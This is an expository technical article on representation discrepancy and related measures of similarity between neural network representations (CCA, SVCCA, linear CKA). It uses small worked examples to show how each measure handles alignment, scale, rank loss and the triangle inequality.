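# Representation discrepancy: comparing learned feature spaces after the best linear map

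## Why must two feature spaces be aligned before they are compared?

Representation discrepancy measures how much the internal activity of two neural networks differs on the same inputs, after a linear map has brought one network's activity as close as possible to the other's. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (Kim, Kim and Sohn, 2025) introduced it to study forgetting, comparing an earlier and a later copy of the same network. The idea of fitting one set of activations to another is older, and related measures include canonical correlation analysis (CCA), its variant SVCCA, and linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). All of these measures treat some differences between networks as unimportant, and they vary largely in which differences they ignore.

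### A representation is a matrix

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, also called units, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as the matrix of one layer's activations on a fixed set of inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each row is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, so the matrix is a cloud of points.

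A feature is something else: a property of the input that one can read from the representation, usually along a direction, meaning as a weighted sum of neurons. A feature may happen to sit on a single neuron, but it need not. (The literature is loose here. Kim and colleagues use "feature" for a whole activation vector, and other papers use it for a neuron.)

Suppose four inputs are shapes that differ in two features, color (red or blue) and form (round or square). The features are written s1 and s2, and each is coded as +1 or −1. If a layer has two neurons, and the first outputs s1 and the second outputs s2, then the representation X has the rows (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). These are the corners of a square with sides of length 2. A reader can check every measure on this example by hand.

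### Neuron 7 has no fixed counterpart

When two networks see the same inputs, the rows of their feature matrices correspond, but the columns don't. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of n neurons allows n! such orderings, which is more than 3.6 million for ten neurons. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) multiplies these counts across the layers to get the number of relabellings for a whole network. Which neuron learns which feature depends on the random initial weights.

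So subtracting one matrix from the other is not a useful way to compare them. If a second network has the same two neurons with their labels swapped, it outputs s2 and s1 instead of s1 and s2. Its activations match X on two of the four inputs, but on the other two they are 2√2 ≈ 2.83 away, the largest distance between any two points of the square.

Two networks can differ by more than the order of their neurons. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and were almost equally accurate (58.65% to 58.84%). They paired each unit of one network with the most correlated unit of another. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from around 0.3 to nearly 1, so some units had a near-perfect match and others had no close match. Groups of units tended to span the same subspaces in different networks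 even though the individual units differed. For example, the paper suggests that one network might represent human faces with six units and another with five. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) reports that almost no single neuron, or small set of neurons, learns a matching representation. The two results are in some tension and use different criteria for a match, but neither supports comparing networks neuron by neuron.

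### A change that the next layer can undo

A more general reason to align first is that an invertible linear map can change the features without changing anything downstream, provided the next layer's weights compensate. The next layer begins by multiplying the activations X by a weight matrix W. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) show in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if X is replaced by XA, where A is any invertible matrix, and W by A⁻¹W, the product is still XAA⁻¹W = XW.

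In the four-point example, suppose the next layer computes 3·s1 + 1·s2. If the first neuron is changed to output s1 + s2 and the second still outputs s2, then A has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The compensated weights are 3 and −2.

| Original activations | Output, weights (3, 1) | Transformed activations | Output, weights (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | (2, 1) | 4 |
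| (1, −1) | 2 | (0, −1) | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | (0, 1) | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | −4 | (−2, −1) | −4 |

The outputs agree on every input, but the square has become a slanted parallelogram. The second and third inputs, at opposite corners, were 2.83 apart and are now 2 apart. The distance between the first and second has grown from 2 to 2.83. If we judged similarity by which inputs lie close together, we would conclude that the two networks differ, even though they behave identically.

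The similarities between a trained network's hidden vectors can change while its predictions stay the same. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted an invertible map into a small classifier of handwritten digits and compensated for it in the final layer, so all predictions stayed the same. The cosine similarity between pairs of hidden vectors (the cosine of the angle between them) changed by 0.13 on average, and the sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after had a mean Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all members) of 0.72. Cain describes this as roughly 28% of neighbours changing, which overstates the change, because two sets of ten with that overlap share about eight members.

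Networks without nonlinearities can solve the same task with very different hidden representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every solution of a two-layer linear network and picked one whose hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant while the network still solves its task. They also found that requiring the smallest weights fixes the hidden representation except for a rotation or reflection. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied nonlinear networks that solve XOR, the task of telling whether two binary inputs differ. This is equivalent to the four-point example with the product s1·s2 as its label. With more neurons than the task needs, two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have nearly uncorrelated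 tables of dot products between inputs.

The compensation argument shows that the next layer can absorb any invertible map, but not that the layer itself could have produced the transformed activations. Most layers end in a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU layer could never output the negative entries in the table, or X itself, which comes from a linear layer in the four-point example. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which maps can pass through each common nonlinearity. For ReLU, these are only reorderings of the neurons and positive rescalings of each one. They tested this on an image classifier by transforming the weights of one layer and retraining the later ones. A random reordering with rescaling reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation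 did. So individual neurons may be meaningful in ReLU networks, even though their numbering is arbitrary.

### Which maps to allow

To compare two feature spaces, we must first choose a class of maps whose effects we won't count as differences. Four classes are relevant here, each containing the one before it.

A permutation reorders the neurons and preserves every activation value, as well as all distances and angles between inputs.

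A rotation or reflection (an orthogonal map) preserves distances and angles but can change what each neuron represents. Turning the square by 45 degrees, for example, makes the two neurons output (s1 − s2)/√2 and (s1 + s2)/√2, so each neuron mixes both features.

An invertible linear map can also stretch and shear the space, as in the table. It preserves whatever a linear readout could extract, because the readout can apply the inverse map first.

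An arbitrary linear map may send some directions to zero, as when it maps (s1, s2) to (s1, 0). It preserves only linear relations, such as one input's activations being the average of two others'.

A score is invariant to a class of maps if applying any of them to a representation leaves the score unchanged. When a score compares two representations, it may be invariant to maps of only one of them. Kornblith and colleagues point out that when X is predicted from Y by linear regression, applying an invertible linear map to Y does not change the share of variance explained, because the regression coefficients adjust to compensate, but applying one to X can change it.

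None of the four classes includes a shift, such as adding 5 to every output of one neuron. A linear map sends zero to zero, so it cannot in general undo a shift. Many measures therefore start by centering the data, subtracting each column's average from its entries. The columns of the four-point example already average zero.

More invariance does not always make a score better. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a comparison should ignore all invertible linear maps, because the next layer can undo them. Kornblith and colleagues objected that these maps do affect training. Their argument relies on principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. In X all directions vary equally, but if the first neuron output 10·s1 instead of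 s1, the first principal component would carry 100/101 of the variance, about 99%. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns along such large directions first (in the linear case, at least), and networks trained from different random starts have similar large components. A score that is invariant to every invertible map ignores the size of the components, so it rates two networks that agree only in their large components the same as two that agree only in their small ones.

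### Scores that are not metrics

Kim and colleagues call representation discrepancy a metric in the loose sense common in machine learning, where the word often means any number worth tracking. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) lists the stricter conditions that a distance between representations must meet to be a metric in the mathematical sense. The distance must be zero exactly when the two representations are equivalent under the allowed maps, it must be the same in both directions, and it must obey the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Clustering methods rely on the triangle inequality, because without it two networks could both be close to a third and still be far from each other.

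A dissimilarity score that permits any linear map fails these tests. In the four-point example, let Z be the flattened representation (s1, 0). A linear map takes X to Z perfectly, so the remaining distance is zero even though Z has lost s2, but no linear map takes Z back to X. To guarantee a true metric, Williams and colleagues require the allowed maps to preserve distances and form a group, in which every map has an inverse. That leaves rotations, reflections and permutations. Their metrics can still ignore invertible linear maps, but only if each representation is first rescaled so that it varies equally in all directions. The asymmetry of a score that permits any linear map may be useful for asking how much of the old representation one can still recover from the new one, but it means that the order of the two arguments matters.

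### Linear probes, and the setting of the measure

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some label from the activations of one layer of a frozen network. It is a simple way to find out what information a representation makes available. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because they take a reading without altering the network. In the image classifier ResNet-50, their probes' error on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on layer 12 of the language model Llama-3-8B that distinguishes true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

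A probe measures whether a linear classifier can separate the classes, but the information can be present even when no linear classifier can separate them. In the four-point example, a probe recovers s1 perfectly, and it still does after the transformation in the table, by subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's. But a linear classifier that predicts whether s1 and s2 agree gets at most three of the four points right, even though the two activations together determine the answer.

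Continual learning means training one network on a sequence of tasks, with the aim of doing well at all of them. The network's accuracy on earlier tasks usually drops sharply as it adapts to later ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers usually measure forgetting in the hidden layers by how much a probe's accuracy on an old task falls. To analyse this forgetting, Kim and colleagues proposed representation discrepancy as a substitute that is easier to handle mathematically.

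When the two feature spaces come from the same network at two different times, neuron 7 is the same neuron in both, so the numbering already matches. Alignment is still needed because the activations may have changed a lot even though a newly fitted linear readout can recover everything the old one used.

### What one might want a score to say

Two representations can be "the same" in three senses, and each allows different maps. The first is that they hold the same information, so that a linear readout can get the same things from either. In this sense the parallelogram in the table is equivalent to the square, and a comparison should allow any invertible linear map. The second is that they have the same geometry, with the same inputs close together and the same directions dominant. The square turned by 45 degrees passes this test, but the parallelogram fails it. The third is that the same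 individual units do the same jobs, which matters to anyone who wants to apply an explanation of one neuron to another network. Both the parallelogram and the turned square fail this test, and only reordering the neurons (perhaps with a rescaling of each) is harmless. Representation discrepancy permits any linear map, so it can test only for shared information, and only in one direction at a time.

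## How is representation discrepancy defined and computed?

Kim and colleagues build the measure from four definitions. They train a ReLU network by continual learning and keep a snapshot of it after each task. To see how the representation of task t has changed after further tasks, they run the inputs of task t through the snapshot taken just after task t and a later one, and compare the activations of the same layer in both.

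1. The *representation space* of a snapshot is the set of activation vectors that the layer produces on the inputs of task t. (Despite the name, it is a finite set of points and not a vector space.)
2. The *size* of a representation space is the length of its longest vector.
3. The *distance* between two representation spaces is the largest gap, over all inputs, between the two vectors that one input produces in the two snapshots.
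4. The *representation discrepancy* is the smallest distance that one can reach by applying a single linear map T to all the vectors of the later snapshot.

Let X be the matrix of activations from the earlier snapshot and Y the matrix from the later one, with rows xᵢ and yᵢ for input i. Then

D(X,Y) = min over T of max over i of ‖xᵢ − T yᵢ‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length and T acts on each row written as a column. X is the target and Y is the representation that T transforms.

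The formula nests two optimisations. The inner one holds T fixed and finds the input with the largest error, and the outer one chooses T to minimise that error. For the square in the four-point example and its copy with swapped neurons, leaving Y unchanged (T = identity) gives a largest error of 2.83. Swapping the two neurons back reduces it to zero, so D = 0.

T may be any square matrix, including one that sends some directions to zero. It is square only because both snapshots have the same number of neurons, and a rectangular T would work just as well for two layers of different widths. The activations are those before the ReLU, so they can be negative, as in the four-point example. Since the next layer receives them only after the ReLU, the argument for allowing all linear maps here depends on what a linear readout attached to the layer could recover.

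The third detail is how the vectors are paired. Definition 3 compares the two vectors that belong to the same input, but the paper's appendix defines the distance as the largest gap between any vector of one space and any vector of the other. Under that wording, a representation would have a nonzero discrepancy from itself. For the square, D(X,X) would be √2, because wherever T sends a point, some corner is at least √2 away. The appendix's proofs pair the vectors by input at every step, so the wording looks like a mistake.

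### Why the worst input decides

Representation discrepancy takes the maximum over the inputs, though most people would use the average. The maximum comes from *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, where Guha and Lakshman (2024) wanted to bound forgetting at the network's final output. Their continual learning error limits the distance between the old and new networks' outputs on every input of the old task. They reasoned that if the old network did well on its task, and the new network's output is close to the old one's on every input, the new network will do well too.

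Kim and colleagues moved this idea to the hidden layers, where a plain comparison of activations would count harmless changes as forgetting. They first considered fitting the best linear classifier to each snapshot and taking the largest gap between the two classifiers' outputs, but the optimal classifiers are hard to derive mathematically. They instead aligned the activations directly, which requires neither classifiers nor labels. Taking the maximum over inputs makes proofs easier, because an inequality that holds for every input also holds for the worst one, and their theory of forgetting uses a chain of such inequalities.

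Guha and Lakshman's argument applies only when the maximum is small, which guarantees that no input has moved far. A large maximum may come from one input out of thousands and need not reduce the network's accuracy.

### Finding the best map

For a single input, the error ‖xᵢ − T yᵢ‖ is a convex function of the entries of T, meaning its graph never curves downward. The maximum of convex functions is also convex, so every local minimum of the outer problem is a global minimum. Several maps may reach this minimum, but they all give the same D.

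We can put the problem in a form that general solvers accept by adding one unknown, r, and minimising r subject to ‖xᵢ − T yᵢ‖ ≤ r for every input. This is called a second-order cone program, because the pairs of a vector v and a number r with ‖v‖ ≤ r form a cone. The difficulty is size, since T has w² entries for a layer of w neurons. Kim and colleagues measured D on networks including fully connected ones up to 256 neurons wide, for which T has up to 65,536 entries. Their standard residual network has 8 channels of 32 × 32 values per layer, or 8,192 activations, so a map between two such layers has about 67 million entries. They name no solver for the D values they report.

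*On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) studies nearly the same measure for networks that turn text into vectors. Unlike in Kim and colleagues' version, the map must be invertible and may add a constant vector. Requiring invertibility doesn't change the value, because every matrix has invertible matrices arbitrarily close to it. The paper describes the maximum error as difficult to optimise, so its comparison across layers fits the map by mean squared error and reports the fitted map's largest error. This shortcut, like stopping a solver early, can overestimate the discrepancy but never underestimate it, because no map has a smaller maximum error than the best one.

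The least-squares map, which minimises the sum of squared errors, is far easier to compute because it has a closed form. If YᵀY is invertible, the matrix B = (YᵀY)⁻¹YᵀX makes YB the best prediction of X, and T is the transpose of B. Let E be the root-mean-square error of this fit, which is the square root of the average of ‖xᵢ − T yᵢ‖² over the n inputs. E can be used to bound D from above and below.

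The lower bound follows from the map with the smallest worst-case error. All its errors are at most D, so its root-mean-square error is too. The least-squares map has the smallest root-mean-square error of all, so E ≤ D.

For the upper bound, take the least-squares map. Its squared errors add up to nE², so no single squared error can exceed nE², and its largest error is at most √n·E. The best worst-case error can't be larger than that. Together,

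E ≤ D(X,Y) ≤ √n·E.

Both measures are therefore zero when the fit is perfect, and only then. This usually happens when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, whatever the features are. When the measures aren't zero, they can differ greatly. With 10,000 inputs, the upper bound is a hundred times the lower one. The largest error of the least-squares map gives a tighter upper bound and takes no extra computation once we have the map.

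### One bad input among a thousand

Suppose each snapshot has one neuron and we have 1,000 inputs. On 999 of them the activation hasn't changed, so x = y, and both are +1 or −1. On the last input, y = 1 but x = 3. The map T is now a single number t.

The ordinary inputs have an error of |1 − t| and the odd one has an error of |3 − t|. The larger error is smallest at t = 2, where both equal 1, so D = 1. The map that minimizes the worst-case error therefore doubles every activation and is wrong by 1 on all 1,000 inputs. Predicting zero would give the same error on the ordinary inputs.

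The least-squares number is (999 + 3)/1000 = 1.002. It leaves an error of 0.002 on each ordinary input and 1.998 on the odd input, so E is about 0.063. By this standard the two snapshots are almost the same, and the fit accounts for 99.6% of the summed squares of X. A classifier that uses only the sign of the activation would give each of the 1,000 inputs the same label in both snapshots.

| Map | Error on each of the 999 inputs | Error on the odd input | Root-mean-square error |
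|---|---|---|---|
| t = 2 (smallest worst error) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| t = 1.002 (least squares) | 0.002 | 1.998 | 0.063 |

*On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* uses a shortcut and reports the largest error of the least-squares map. Here that would give 1.998, which is almost twice the true D and very close to the limit of √1000 × 0.063, or about 2.

D doesn't depend on how often each pair of activations occurs. This example has only three distinct pairs, and with one input for each, D would still be 1, while E would be 0.94. As we add copies of the two ordinary pairs, E falls towards zero and D stays at 1. Adding new inputs can raise D but never lower it, because the maximum is then taken over more errors. The maximum is useful to someone who needs a guarantee for every input, since an average can hide one very large error among thousands of small ones. But D is a fragile measure of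 how much two representations differ overall, because a single mislabelled or corrupted image can set its value.

### A stretched feature and a lost feature

The four-point example shows how D behaves when the features themselves change. Let the earlier snapshot be X = (s1, s2), with one feature on each neuron as before.

In the first case, which we call "stretched", later training has made the first feature ten times larger, so Y = (10·s1, s2). Without alignment, the distance between X and Y is 9 on every input. But dividing the first activation of Y by ten recovers X perfectly, so D(X,Y) = 0. Multiplying the first activation of X by ten recovers Y, so D(Y,X) = 0 too.

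In the second case, "lost", the later snapshot contains only the first feature, so Y = s1. (Adding a second neuron to Y that always outputs zero keeps T square.) Any prediction of X from Y then has the form (a·s1, b·s1) for some numbers a and b. Setting a = 1 predicts the first coordinate exactly. The second coordinate is s2, which varies independently of s1. If b isn't zero, b·s1 and s2 have opposite signs on two of the four inputs, and the error there is 1 + |b|. So b = 0 is best, and D(X,Y) = 1. In the other direction, T can predict Y exactly by dropping s2, so D(Y,X) = 0.

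Least squares gives the same value here, E = 1, because the best map errs by the same amount on all four inputs. The size of X is √2, so D is 71% of the size of X, although Y has lost only one of the two features. The share exceeds 50% because lengths combine as in Pythagoras' theorem. If X held m binary features in all their combinations and Y had lost k of them, D would be √k and the size of X would be √m. Losing one feature in a hundred would then give a discrepancy of 10% of the size of X, rather than 1%.

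The "lost" case is an instance of a general rule about rank, which is the number of independent directions that a representation spans. Since a linear map can't create new directions, D(X,Y) = 0 is possible only if the rank of X is no higher than the rank of Y. *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* proves this for its version of the measure, and uses a representation and a flattened copy of it to show that the measure isn't symmetric. (The proof prints the two directions the wrong way round, going by the paper's own definition.)

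The researchers also looked for the asymmetry in trained networks, using 25 copies of the language encoder BERT with different random seeds and two related encoders, ELECTRA and RoBERTa. Some encoders were consistently easier to map to than others, largely regardless of which encoder the map started from. On three of the datasets, encoders of higher rank were harder to map to, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.61. An encoder's rank did not correlate significantly with how well one could map from it. When they artificially reduced the rank by removing the smallest directions of each representation, the distances were roughly symmetric, so rank can explain only part of the pattern.

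### Which changes affect the value

We can read off from the formula which transformations leave D unchanged, and the answer differs for its two arguments.

As in linear regression, an invertible linear map applied to Y changes nothing, because T can undo it. "Stretched" was a case of this.

In general, the only linear maps that can be applied to X without changing D(X,Y) are rotations and reflections. If Q is one of them, it preserves lengths, so the error ‖Qxᵢ − T yᵢ‖ equals ‖xᵢ − Q⁻¹T yᵢ‖, and the minimum over T is the same. Any other linear map A may lengthen or shorten the part of X that Y can't reproduce, but D(AX,Y) is at most ‖A‖·D(X,Y), where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A lengthens any vector.

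If the second feature in the "lost" case is ten times larger in the earlier snapshot, so that X = (s1, 10·s2) and Y = s1, then D(X,Y) = 10, even though the later snapshot has lost the same feature. If the first feature is ten times larger instead, so that X = (10·s1, s2), then D is 1, although X has the same overall magnitude. The discrepancy weights lost features by their magnitude in the earlier snapshot, so losing a small feature adds little to D even if the network relied on it.

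If we multiply all of X by a constant c, D is multiplied by |c|, but rescaling Y doesn't change D. A raw value such as D = 3 therefore means little without the size of X, and raw values aren't comparable between layers with activations of different sizes. The paper on language encoders discussed above reported the raw largest errors, so unless the activations already had a common scale, an encoder would look easy to map to just because its activation vectors were short.

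There is a ceiling, though. T may be the zero matrix, which predicts zero for every input, and then the worst error is the length of the longest vector in X. Hence

0 ≤ D(X,Y) ≤ size of X.

D reaches its maximum when no linear map does better than always predicting zero, which can happen even when Y carries information about X. Suppose the later network outputs only the product s1·s2. This product is the same at opposite corners of the square, so any linear map must send both corners to the same point, and one of the two errors is at least √2. That equals the size of X, so D is at its maximum, even though Y still encodes whether the two features agree.

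### Where the triangle inequality fails

The "lost" case shows that D violates two of the three conditions for a metric, because D is zero in one direction only. D also violates the third, the triangle inequality, as the representations X = (s1, 10·s2), Y = (s1, s2) and Z = s1 show. X is a stretched copy of Y, so D(X,Y) = 0. Z lacks the second feature of Y, so D(Y,Z) = 1. The triangle inequality would require D(X,Z) to be at most 0 + 1, but it is 10.

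What does hold is a weighted version. Let T be the best map from Y to X and S the best map from Z to Y. To get from Z to X we can apply S and then T. The error for one input is xᵢ − TSzᵢ, which we can split into (xᵢ − T yᵢ) + T(yᵢ − Szᵢ). The first part is at most D(X,Y) in length. The second is the error of S after T has acted on it, so its length is at most ‖T‖·D(Y,Z). Since D(X,Z) can't exceed the worst error of this two-step map,

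D(X,Z) ≤ D(X,Y) + ‖T‖·D(Y,Z).

In the example, ‖T‖ = 10 and the two sides are equal. So in continual learning, adding up the discrepancies between successive snapshots doesn't bound the discrepancy between the first and the last. A feature that shrinks during task 2 and disappears during task 3 adds little to the discrepancy at each step, but its loss counts in full when the last snapshot is compared with the first.

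D(X,Y) is therefore less a distance than a cost, namely the worst error that remains after rebuilding the old representation from the new one.

### Dividing by size, symmetrising, adding an intercept

The table shows how several possible changes to the definition affect the cases above and one more, in which a neuron outputs s1 + 5 instead of s1.

| Case | D(X,Y) | D(Y,X) | D(X,Y) divided by size of X | D(X,Y), rotations and reflections only | D(X,Y) with an intercept |
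|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched: X = (s1, s2), Y = (10·s1, s2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Lost: X = (s1, s2), Y = (s1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Large feature lost: X = (s1, 10·s2), Y = (s1, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0.995 | 10 | 10 |
| Shifted: X = s1, Y = s1 + 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Dividing by the size of X puts the result between 0 and 1 and removes the overall scale, so one should at least do this before comparing layers. But it doesn't make all features count equally, as the second and third rows show. The size is also a maximum, so it depends on a single input, just as D does. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the odd input raises the size of X from 1 to 3, so the relative discrepancy is a third. The relative discrepancy is still asymmetric and still violates the triangle inequality (the three representations above give 0, 0.71 and 0.995).

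We could make the measure symmetric by taking the larger of D(X,Y) and D(Y,X). The result would be zero only if each representation is a linear image of the other, but it would no longer show which of the two had lost something. The triangle inequality would still fail, since the three representations above again give 0, 1 and 10.

*On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* notes that if we transform both X and Y to bring them as close together as possible, the distance is always zero, because we can shrink both towards a single point. The paper also defines a version that does obey the triangle inequality, by applying every invertible map to X and taking the largest discrepancy. However, multiplying X by a constant multiplies D by the same constant, so this largest value is infinite unless D(X,Y) is zero, and the measure can only separate perfect matches from everything else.

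Restricting T to rotations and reflections, as Williams and colleagues do, also works for the worst-case distance. *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* proves this with shifts also allowed. However, the restriction raises the "stretched" entry in the first row of the table from 0 to 9, so it doesn't suit anyone who wants to ignore changes that a linear readout can undo.

Adding an intercept means replacing T yᵢ with T yᵢ + b, where the vector b is the same for all inputs. The problem stays convex. In the "shifted" case, the earlier activations were 1 and −1, and the later ones are 6 and 4. No single factor helps, because a positive one increases the error on the second input and a negative one increases the error on the first. D is therefore at its ceiling, as if the feature had disappeared, although the only change was adding 5. With an intercept, D is zero. The problem may be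 milder in real layers, which have many neurons, because T can use a combination of them as a makeshift intercept if that combination is nearly constant. Kim and colleagues leave the intercept out, which is consistent with the rest of their setup, because neither their networks nor their linear classifiers have one as defined in the paper.

Centering both representations first also removes the shift, but it isn't quite equivalent to allowing an intercept. The mean is the constant that minimizes squared error, while the worst error is minimized by the center of the smallest ball containing all the points. If 999 activations are 0 and one is 2, the longest vector has length 1.998 after subtracting the mean, but length 1 after subtracting 1. With an intercept, the radius of that smallest ball replaces the size of X as the upper bound on D.

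## How does it relate to CCA, SVCCA and linear CKA?

The least-squares map that bounds D from both sides also connects D to the older measures. The share of X's variance that this map explains is the linear-fit R². Kornblith and colleagues showed that R², CCA and linear CKA all add up the same comparisons between the principal components of X and those of Y, and differ only in how they weight them.

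### One set of overlaps

Let X and Y be matrices with one row for each of the same n inputs and one column per neuron. X has p columns and Y has q. Both are centered, and for simplicity we assume that no neuron is a weighted sum of the others in its layer.

Principal component analysis of X gives each of the n inputs a score on each component, so each component has a list of n scores. Let λᵢ be the sum of the squares of the i-th list, which is n times the variance along that component, and let uᵢ be the same list rescaled to length 1. The corresponding quantities for Y are μⱼ and vⱼ. Lists for different components of the same representation are at right angles to each other.

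The overlap between component i of X and component j of Y is

mᵢⱼ = (uᵢ · vⱼ)².

This is the squared correlation between the two lists of scores, so it lies between 0 and 1. Individual neurons no longer appear in the formula, so the two layers can have different widths.

In the four-point example, s1 and s2 each have a sum of squares of 4. For X = (s1, s2), this gives u₁ = s1/2, u₂ = s2/2 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 4. In the "stretched" case, where Y = (10·s1, s2), the lists v₁ and v₂ are the same as u₁ and u₂, but μ₁ = 400 and μ₂ = 4. The overlaps are m₁₁ = m₂₂ = 1 and m₁₂ = m₂₁ = 0.

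**Linear-fit R².** A linear map applied to Y can produce any weighted sum of the lists vⱼ, and nothing else. By Pythagoras' theorem, the share of uᵢ that such a sum can reproduce is

rᵢ = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ.

Component i contributes λᵢ to the summed squares of X, and the fit recovers the share rᵢ of it. Adding over all components gives

R² = Σᵢ λᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ mᵢⱼ / Σᵢ λᵢ.

So R² is an average of the recovered shares, weighted by the variance of each component of X. The variances of Y don't appear in this average.

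**CCA.** CCA looks for a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search among sums that are uncorrelated with the ones it has already found, until the smaller representation has no directions left. This gives the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. A correlation doesn't depend on scale, so we can start from the lists uᵢ and vⱼ instead of the neurons. The canonical correlations are then the singular values of the table of dot products uᵢ · vⱼ. (Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its principal axes.) Their squares always add up to the sum of the squared entries, so

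mean squared CCA = Σₖ ρₖ² / min(p, q) = Σᵢⱼ mᵢⱼ / min(p, q).

Every canonical correlation ρₖ counts equally, however little variance its components carry. Some papers average ρₖ instead of ρₖ², but the two averages are equal in the four-point cases below because every correlation there is 0 or 1.

**Linear CKA.** CKA starts from a different place. For each representation it computes the table of dot products between all pairs of inputs, treats each table as one long list of n² numbers, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The table for X is XXᵀ, which equals the sum of λᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ over its components, and the table for Y is the corresponding sum of μⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ. The dot product of uᵢuᵢᵀ and vⱼvⱼᵀ, read as lists, is (uᵢ · vⱼ)², which is again the overlap. Hence

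CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ mᵢⱼ / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²).

Linear CKA uses both sets of variances as weights. Its numerator equals the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX, so you can calculate the score without computing the components. Statisticians knew the same formula decades earlier as the RV coefficient and as Tucker's congruence coefficient. Linear CKA is called "linear" to distinguish it from versions of CKA that replace the dot product with another measure of similarity between inputs.

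| Measure | Weight on the overlap mᵢⱼ | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | 1 | min(p, q) |
| Linear-fit R² (X from Y) | λᵢ | Σ λᵢ |
| Linear CKA | λᵢ μⱼ | √Σ λᵢ² · √Σ μⱼ² |

Kornblith and colleagues also found that canonical ridge, a regularised form of CCA, varies continuously between CCA, R² and linear CKA. It penalises large weights on the neurons, with penalty κ_X for X and κ_Y for Y, and multiplies each overlap by λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ_X) and μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ_Y). With no penalty, both factors are 1, which gives CCA. If κ_Y stays at 0 and κ_X grows, the first factor becomes proportional to λᵢ, and with a suitable normalisation the score approaches R². If both penalties grow together, it approaches CKA. They didn't recommend canonical ridge for exploring networks, because the user has to choose the penalties, and that choice makes "similar" harder to interpret.

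### From R² to D

On centered data the squared errors of the least-squares map add up to (1 − R²)·‖X‖_F², where ‖X‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of X. The root-mean-square error E is therefore √((1 − R²)/n)·‖X‖_F. Since D lies between E and √n·E,

√((1 − R²)/n)·‖X‖_F ≤ D(X,Y) ≤ √(1 − R²)·‖X‖_F.

In the "lost" case, where Y = s1, the map recovers all of u₁ and none of u₂, so R² = 0.5. With ‖X‖_F = √8 and n = 4, the bounds are 1 and 2, and D equals the lower bound.

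For 10,000 inputs with a root-mean-square length of 1, a fit with R² = 0.99 guarantees only that D is between 0.1 and 10. The overlaps can't narrow this range, because they measure how much of each component Y can reproduce over all inputs combined, while D depends on how the remaining error is distributed among the inputs.

D treats scale as R² does, ignoring it in Y but not in X, which places both between CCA and CKA.

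### What SVCCA's threshold removes

CCA is sensitive to noise because it weights all directions equally. Suppose two layers of 100 neurons share ten large directions exactly, and the other 90 directions in each layer hold only faint, unrelated noise. With plenty of inputs, CCA is about 0.1 because each noise direction counts as much as each shared one, while R² is close to 1.

Raghu and colleagues designed SVCCA in 2017 to deal with this problem. Klabunde and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

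1. Center each neuron's activations in both representations.
2. Run principal component analysis on each representation separately, and keep the largest components until together they explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%.
3. Run CCA on the components that remain.
4. Average the canonical correlations.

Convolutional layers can have a very large number of activations, so Raghu and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform to each channel. This splits the problem into smaller blocks that CCA can handle separately.

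The threshold removes small directions, whether they hold noise or a feature that the network needs. The "stretched" case is very close to the threshold. In Y = (10·s1, s2), the first component carries 400/404 of the variance, or 99.01%, so a 99% threshold keeps s1 and discards s2. With a factor of 9 instead of 10, it would carry 98.8%, and SVCCA would keep both. The score is 1 in either case, since s1 is also in X and the average runs over the smaller number of components. But after s2 is discarded, Y is the same as in the "lost" case.

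In a new case, "opposed", X = (10·s1, s2) and Y = (s1, 10·s2), so each representation emphasises a different feature. Rescaling the neurons of either one gives the other, so CCA and R² are both 1. But SVCCA keeps only s1 from X and only s2 from Y, which are uncorrelated, so its score is 0.

SVCCA is therefore invariant to an invertible linear map only if the retained components still span the same subspace afterward. A gradual change in scale does not affect the score until a component crosses the retention threshold, when the score can jump.

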